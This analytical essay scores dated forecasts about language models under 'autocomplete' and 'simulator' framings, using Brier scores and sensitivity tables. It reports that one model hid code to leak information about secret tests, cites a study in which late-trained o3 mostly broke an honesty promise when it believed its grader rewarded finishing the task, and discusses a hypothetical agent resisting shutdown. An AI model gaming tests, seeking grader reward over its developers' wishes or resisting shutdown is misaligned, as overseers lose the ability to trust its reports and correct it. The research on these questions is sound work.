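A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 100%, and one who matches the baseline has a score of zero. Anna's skill is 36% against a constant forecast of 50% but about 1.5% against the past failure rate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, although the gain from gaming them shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Skill scores are useful for describing a record but shouldn't decide who wins a prize.

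A past failure rate can also be too weak a baseline when models improve quickly. In that case, the scorer could extrapolate the trend in earlier scores to get a probability for each task. The baseline must use only information that was public when Anna made her forecasts. If the scorer sets it at 80% because the assistant turned out to fail eight tasks in ten, the baseline will match her exactly and make her look as if she knew nothing.

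The forecasters being compared must also answer the same questions. If Ben scores 0.05 on whether models can still write limericks and Anna scores 0.16 on planning, that doesn't show Ben is the better forecaster, because his questions were easier. This makes published records hard to compare, because sceptics and enthusiasts tend to make predictions about different things. The scorer can compare each forecaster with a baseline on their own questions, but the two skill scores still won't be strictly comparable.

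### The charge of false precision

Many people would object to this calculation. If Anna wrote only that failure was "likely", the scorer supplied the 80%, and a ratio of 6.9 to 1 makes a guess look like a measurement. Wintle and colleagues report that professionals often prefer words to numbers for this reason. When Alan Barnes promoted putting figures such as "1/10" after verbal judgements in a Canadian intelligence unit, members of the unit resisted because they worried that readers would think somebody had calculated the numbers scientifically. Barnes reported that they got used to the figures, which drew more attention to the judgements.

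The unit's analysts could choose numbers for their own forecasts, whereas a scorer working from old posts has to supply numbers for somebody else, so the objection has more force here. But leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the guess. A grader who reads "likely" and calls eight failures out of ten a good result has also decided roughly what the word means, without telling anyone. It is better to try a range of numbers and report all the answers:

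| Number used for "likely" | With eight hits | With seven hits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 to 1 for Anna | 1.8 to 1 for Anna |
| 70% | 5.3 to 1 for Anna | 2.3 to 1 for Anna |
| 80% | 6.9 to 1 for Anna | 1.7 to 1 for Anna |
| 90% | 4.4 to 1 for Anna | 2.0 to 1 for Chloe |
| 95% | 1.7 to 1 for Anna | 11 to 1 for Chloe |

With eight hits, every translation in the table favours Anna, though the strength of the evidence varies by a factor of four. With seven hits, the winner depends on what she meant by "likely", so we should report the result as unsettled. A single figure of 1.7 to 1 would have hidden this.

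The scorer has to choose the range before calculating anything and use the same number for all ten predictions in each calculation. Otherwise, a friendly scorer could read "likely" as 95% wherever the assistant failed and 55% wherever it passed, which would give Anna much of the freedom Chloe had.

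## A worked scoring of autocomplete and simulator

Anna and Ben are fictional, but real people have made forecasts from views much like theirs. Scoring five of these forecasts for each metaphor shows how the procedure works. The totals can't settle which metaphor is better, because the ten forecasts are a small sample, hand-picked from the public record in December 2026, when most of the outcomes were already known.

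### Rules for the example

Each forecast gets a Brier score, on which lower is better and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. None of the speakers stated a probability, so the scorer has to supply one from the wording:

| Wording | Probability | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system of this kind can do it | 99% | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| A flat statement | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
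| A hedged statement, or one that the scorer has to infer | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Each forecast also gets two verdicts. The strict verdict uses the reading least favourable to the speaker that a reasonable person could defend, and the generous verdict uses the most favourable. If the speaker made no forecast under a reading, or nobody has run a test that would settle it, the score is 0.25. A forecast of 50% would get the same score, so the item neither helps nor hurts the speaker against the baseline.

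### What the need for a date removes

Only dated statements count, which removes about half of the candidates. For autocomplete, a natural starting list combines the seven claims in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* with five forecasts that have a named speaker and a date. The seven claims don't count because they are widely held positions rather than forecasts that somebody made on a known date.

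Four of the nine candidates on the simulator list drop out. Three are conclusions that a critic of janus's 2022 essay reported hearing from its readers, but the critic didn't say who drew them or when. They are that language models could never outdo people because they only simulate people, that base models couldn't have any awareness of their own situation, and that larger models would only be more faithful simulations and therefore safe. The fourth is emergent misalignment, which defenders of the framing explained only after the result. In all, 11 of the 21 candidates drop out.

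These removals affect the two metaphors unequally. The critic reported that some of the readers' predictions had already failed, so leaving them out makes the simulator framing look better. Leaving out emergent misalignment removes what looks like that framing's best success.

At least one of the failed predictions, that a model can't surpass the people whose writing it learns from, never followed from the framing. Suppose a web page lists a large number and then its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factor the number. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than writing it. janus had also rejected the idea, so a scorer shouldn't count that failure against the essay even if somebody finds a dated example.

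### Five forecasts for autocomplete

Two of the five forecasts are plain misses. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", but GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers. Vitor bet in 2022 that image models wouldn't be able to draw three of five odd scenes by June 2025, but GPT-4o drew all five. Applying his forecast to language models requires an unusually large bridging assumption, that the same lack of a world model limits both kinds of model.

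In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text. This came true for OpenAI's o1 a year later, and it counts as a hit on both readings.

Gary Marcus made the forecast about invented facts in March 2024, when he predicted that there would be no robust solution to hallucinations that year. Even his sternest grader marked this as true. The forecast covered only 2024, so later events can't change its score. But people who call language models autocomplete usually mean something more lasting, that a system that always produces a likely next word will produce one whether or not it knows the answer.

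Figures from late 2026 give that broader claim mixed support. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and reports how often, when a model doesn't answer correctly, it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) puts this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

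These rates are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. If two models each fail to answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4% gives about two. Some of the best models clearly still invent facts. But all four of these models produce text one token at a time, so generating text this way can't alone explain why one guesses 15 times as often as another. Differences in post-training are a likelier explanation. A low rate isn't a full solution, since a model could achieve one by declining every question it found at all difficult.

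The last forecast concerns original mathematics and is the weakest evidence of the five. In September 2024, Marcus called it "misleading" to suggest that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. If he meant that AI wouldn't solve it, the proof of November 2026 makes this a miss. If he was only complaining about publicity, he made no forecast. Either way, the general claim that such systems can't do original mathematics looks doubtful. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites an unreleased OpenAI model's machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

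| Speaker and date | Reading | Bridging assumption | Probability | Outcome by December 2026 | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, July 2020 | A system trained only on text can't complete "Three plus five equals" | Arithmetic requires a link to something outside text | 99% | Wrong | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Vitor, June 2022 | Image models won't be able to combine the parts of a scene by June 2025 | The scenes require a world model, which such systems lack | 75% | Wrong | 0.56 | 0.56 |
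| McCoy and colleagues, September 2023 | Models do better when the right answer is probable text | Next-word training still shapes the finished assistant | 90% | Right for o1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Marcus, March 2024 | Models will keep inventing facts through 2024 | Post-training won't fix it in that time | 90% | Right | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Marcus, September 2024 | AI won't prove the Riemann hypothesis | A proof requires reasoning that pattern-matching can't supply | 75% | Wrong, or no forecast | 0.56 | 0.25 |
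| Average | | | | | 0.43 | 0.36 |

### What the simulator essay rules out

janus wrote the 2022 essay to give people a better way of thinking about base models, and most of it isn't about the future. A scorer has to look for sentences that some observation could contradict. Two passages about base models qualify, along with a contrast between prediction and reinforcement learning.

In a passage about prompts, janus wrote that different configurations, meaning different texts for the model to continue, "will be differently capable". People kept finding that rewording the prompt let GPT-3 do more than earlier tests had shown, and janus saw no sign of this slowing. Astral Codex Ten's review of the essay retells one of its examples, in which a user got a poor answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. On this view, it would be surprising if a base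 model answered equally well whatever character the prompt implied.

That example can't count as a test, because it came before the forecast. Matthew Khoriaty's later experiment comes closer to a test. In it, a forum user who had posted insecure code also became sexist more often, which fits the idea that a base model keeps to the character it has been given. But Khoriaty measured sexism, not the quality of answers, so a strict scorer would call the forecast untested.

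In the other passage, which is about goals, janus asked what to expect if a base model were an agent that valued predicting text correctly. Such an agent would try to make text easier to predict and to become better at predicting, and it would resist being switched off, since it can't predict anything once it's off. janus wrote that such behaviour "would be very unexpected in GPT". The reason is that a base model in training never writes anything that affects what it sees next, so training can't reward it for steering events.

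The simulator metaphor predicts that a base model won't resist being switched off. But janus called GPT a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning insofar as it has learned the objective it was trained on and no other. If a base model did resist, a defender could therefore say that it wasn't inner-aligned. Few people have tested the prediction directly, and companies seldom release their largest base models. A generous scorer could count the lack of a well-known counterexample as a hit, while a strict one would leave the question open.

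Scott Alexander's review makes a bolder version of the same claim. He imagined a person whose job was to predict the text of an old manuscript in Oxford. That person might telephone the librarian, but he thought GPT wouldn't consider it, even if it could explain how to make the call. He didn't expect this to change however good GPT became at prediction ("GPT-4, GPT-5, whatever"). Some copies of the post show no date, but it describes ChatGPT as released and GPT-4 as forthcoming, so he must have written it between November 2022 and March 2023.

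Read strictly, this forecast is a miss, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does much more than continue text. When the evaluation group METR tested it, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. This showed the same kind of initiative as calling the librarian, but was less honest. However, Alexander went on to distinguish a pure GPT from one that had been through reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.6 Sol is of the second kind. The generous reading, that his forecast covers only pure GPTs, is more natural here, although it makes the names "GPT-4" and "GPT-5" misleading to anyone who knows them as products.

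### What reinforcement learning would change

janus contrasted prediction with reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on how a whole answer turns out. Rewards of that kind can encourage behaviour that is useful for almost any goal, and janus argued that training on prediction doesn't encourage it in the same way. A scorer might infer a forecast that reinforcement learning will push language models towards pursuing reward. However, when janus came to models trained first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning, the essay only asked how their behaviour would change.

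Alexander did answer that question. He had previously thought that ChatGPT's training had stopped it from being a simulator. He then wrote that "GPT can only simulate", and that if trainers punish it for simulating bad characters, it will simulate good ones instead. On his account, ChatGPT only ever plays a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. He said openly that he had changed his mind, which makes the later view easy to score.

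The best test so far is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers want or to seek a high score from its grader, the automatic process that evaluates its answers. The two are normally impossible to tell apart, because a sensible developer uses a grader that rewards the right behaviour. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded different behaviour from what the developer wanted.

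They couldn't simply write this in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Instead, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy of the model learned from these that the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose wishes the model follows:

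gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

Here, f is a behaviour and R is how often the model shows it. A positive gap means the model's behaviour favours the grader. The researchers tested the method on three models, each trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it correctly identified which one every time.

They then applied it to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

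| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. The same tendency appeared across 14 coding tests, in matters as trivial as the choice between single and double quotation marks, though its strength varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little during training. So reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more sensitive to its grader in particular.

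Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

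### One result, two simulator forecasts

The o3 result counts differently for the two people who used the simulator metaphor. It is a hit for janus if we read the essay generously, as saying that reinforcement learning would push models towards reward. A strict reading gives it 0.25, because the essay left the question open.

A strict scorer would record a miss for Alexander, because reinforcement learning did not settle the model on one good character. The late version kept or broke its promises depending on what it predicted would score well. A generous scorer would say the result doesn't test Alexander's forecast, because the forecast assumed that bad characters would be punished, and this run had no safety training. In the same post, Alexander also warned that a model trained this way might simulate an agent with bad goals, so he could cite the result as support.

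Ben could also defend the simulator metaphor by saying that the late version is simulating a student who writes whatever the examiner wants. That may be a helpful picture, but if the model had ignored its grader, he could have said that it was simulating a student with firm principles. His explanation counts as a forecast only if he names the student before the experiment.

Recent theoretical work offers an explanation that doesn't mention characters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is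 very rare at first.

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its success, the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60% after one round and to 69% after two. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this effect in a small artificial system that rewarded answers only for their quality. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good answers and rarer if they tended to accompany poor ones.

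This account competes with the simulator framing on only some points. It explains how a trait spreads once it goes along with success, but not which traits go together in a particular model. A defender of the simulator framing could predict that the same traits will go together in the model as in human writing, so rewarding one habit of a flatterer would also bring out the others. That prediction would fail if unrelated habits spread just as often. Nobody had recorded such a forecast before these studies, so the studies add nothing to the simulator score beyond the o3 result.

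| Speaker and date | Reading | Bridging assumption | Probability | Outcome by December 2026 | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| janus, September 2022 | A base model's answers are as good as the character its prompt implies | The model has abilities that an ordinary prompt doesn't bring out | 90% | Behaviour follows character in one test, which didn't measure quality | 0.25 | 0.01 |
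| janus, September 2022 | A base model has no stable goals of its own | Training on prediction leaves no other objective behind | 90% | Few direct tests, no well-known counterexample | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Alexander, winter 2022–23 | GPT won't become an agent, however good it gets at prediction | "GPT" means a model without post-training | 75% | Wrong for assistants, no clear counterexample among base models | 0.56 | 0.06 |
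| Alexander, winter 2022–23 | Reinforcement learning makes the model play a good character | Graders reward good behaviour | 90% | Late o3 sided with its grader, but had no safety training | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| janus, September 2022 | Reinforcement learning, unlike prediction, pushes a model towards reward | This also holds for a model trained on prediction first | 75% | Yes for o3, no for Olmo 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
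| Average | | | | | 0.42 | 0.08 |

### Which metaphor wins?

On the strict reading, the two metaphors score almost the same, and both do much worse than the 0.25 baseline, which is the score for answering 50% every time. On the generous reading, simulator does much better than the baseline, but autocomplete still does worse.

The difference between a metaphor's scores under the two readings is more informative than either score. It is 0.07 for autocomplete, because only one of the five verdicts depends on the reading, and 0.34 for the simulator framing, because all five do. Bender and Koller named an arithmetic sum and Vitor agreed to a list of pictures, which left little to interpret. janus and Alexander described what kind of thing a language model is, so a scorer has to work out what they would have expected to see. Part of this difference comes from the choice of forecasts, since a failure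 list and a bet are designed to be easy to check.

The simulator framing's low generous score also has less evidence behind it than four hits would suggest. Two of the hits are nearly the same claim, that a model trained only to predict doesn't act on goals of its own, and both rely on the absence of a well-known counterexample. Averaging the strict and generous scores gives the framing 0.25, the same as the baseline.

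Small changes are enough to reverse the strict ranking:

| Change | Autocomplete, strict | Autocomplete, generous | Simulator, strict | Simulator, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Read "no pure language model can" as 93%, not 99% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Drop the arithmetic forecast | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Drop Alexander's forecast about good characters | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
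| Count only McCoy and colleagues for autocomplete and only janus for simulator | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The 93% comes from surveys in which people took "impossible" to mean a chance of about 7% on average. Using it puts autocomplete slightly ahead on the strict reading. Dropping the arithmetic forecast widens that lead and brings autocomplete's score on the generous reading below the 0.25 baseline, so whether it beats the baseline depends on one sum from 2020. Dropping Alexander's forecast about good characters instead puts the simulator framing clearly ahead on both readings.

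The result also depends on the scoring rule. On the logarithmic score, where 50% on everything earns 0.69 and lower is again better, autocomplete gets 1.52 on the strict reading and the simulator framing gets 1.15, which turns the near tie into a clear lead for the simulator framing. The arithmetic forecast accounts for most of the difference, because this rule penalises a confident "cannot" very heavily. Without that forecast, autocomplete would get 0.75 and win.

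The result depends most on which forecasts are attributed to each metaphor. None of the five autocomplete forecasters gave the word "autocomplete" as their reason. Bender and Koller wrote before the phrase "stochastic parrot" existed, Vitor was talking about world models, and Marcus thinks language models lack explicit symbols. Only McCoy and colleagues reasoned from next-word prediction to a pattern of errors. If a scorer counts only their forecast for autocomplete and only janus's three for the simulator framing, autocomplete scores higher on both readings, with a nearly perfect score.

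But that score comes from a single forecast, which also fits the simulator metaphor. McCoy and colleagues deserve most of the credit because of the premises they added to the word "autocomplete".
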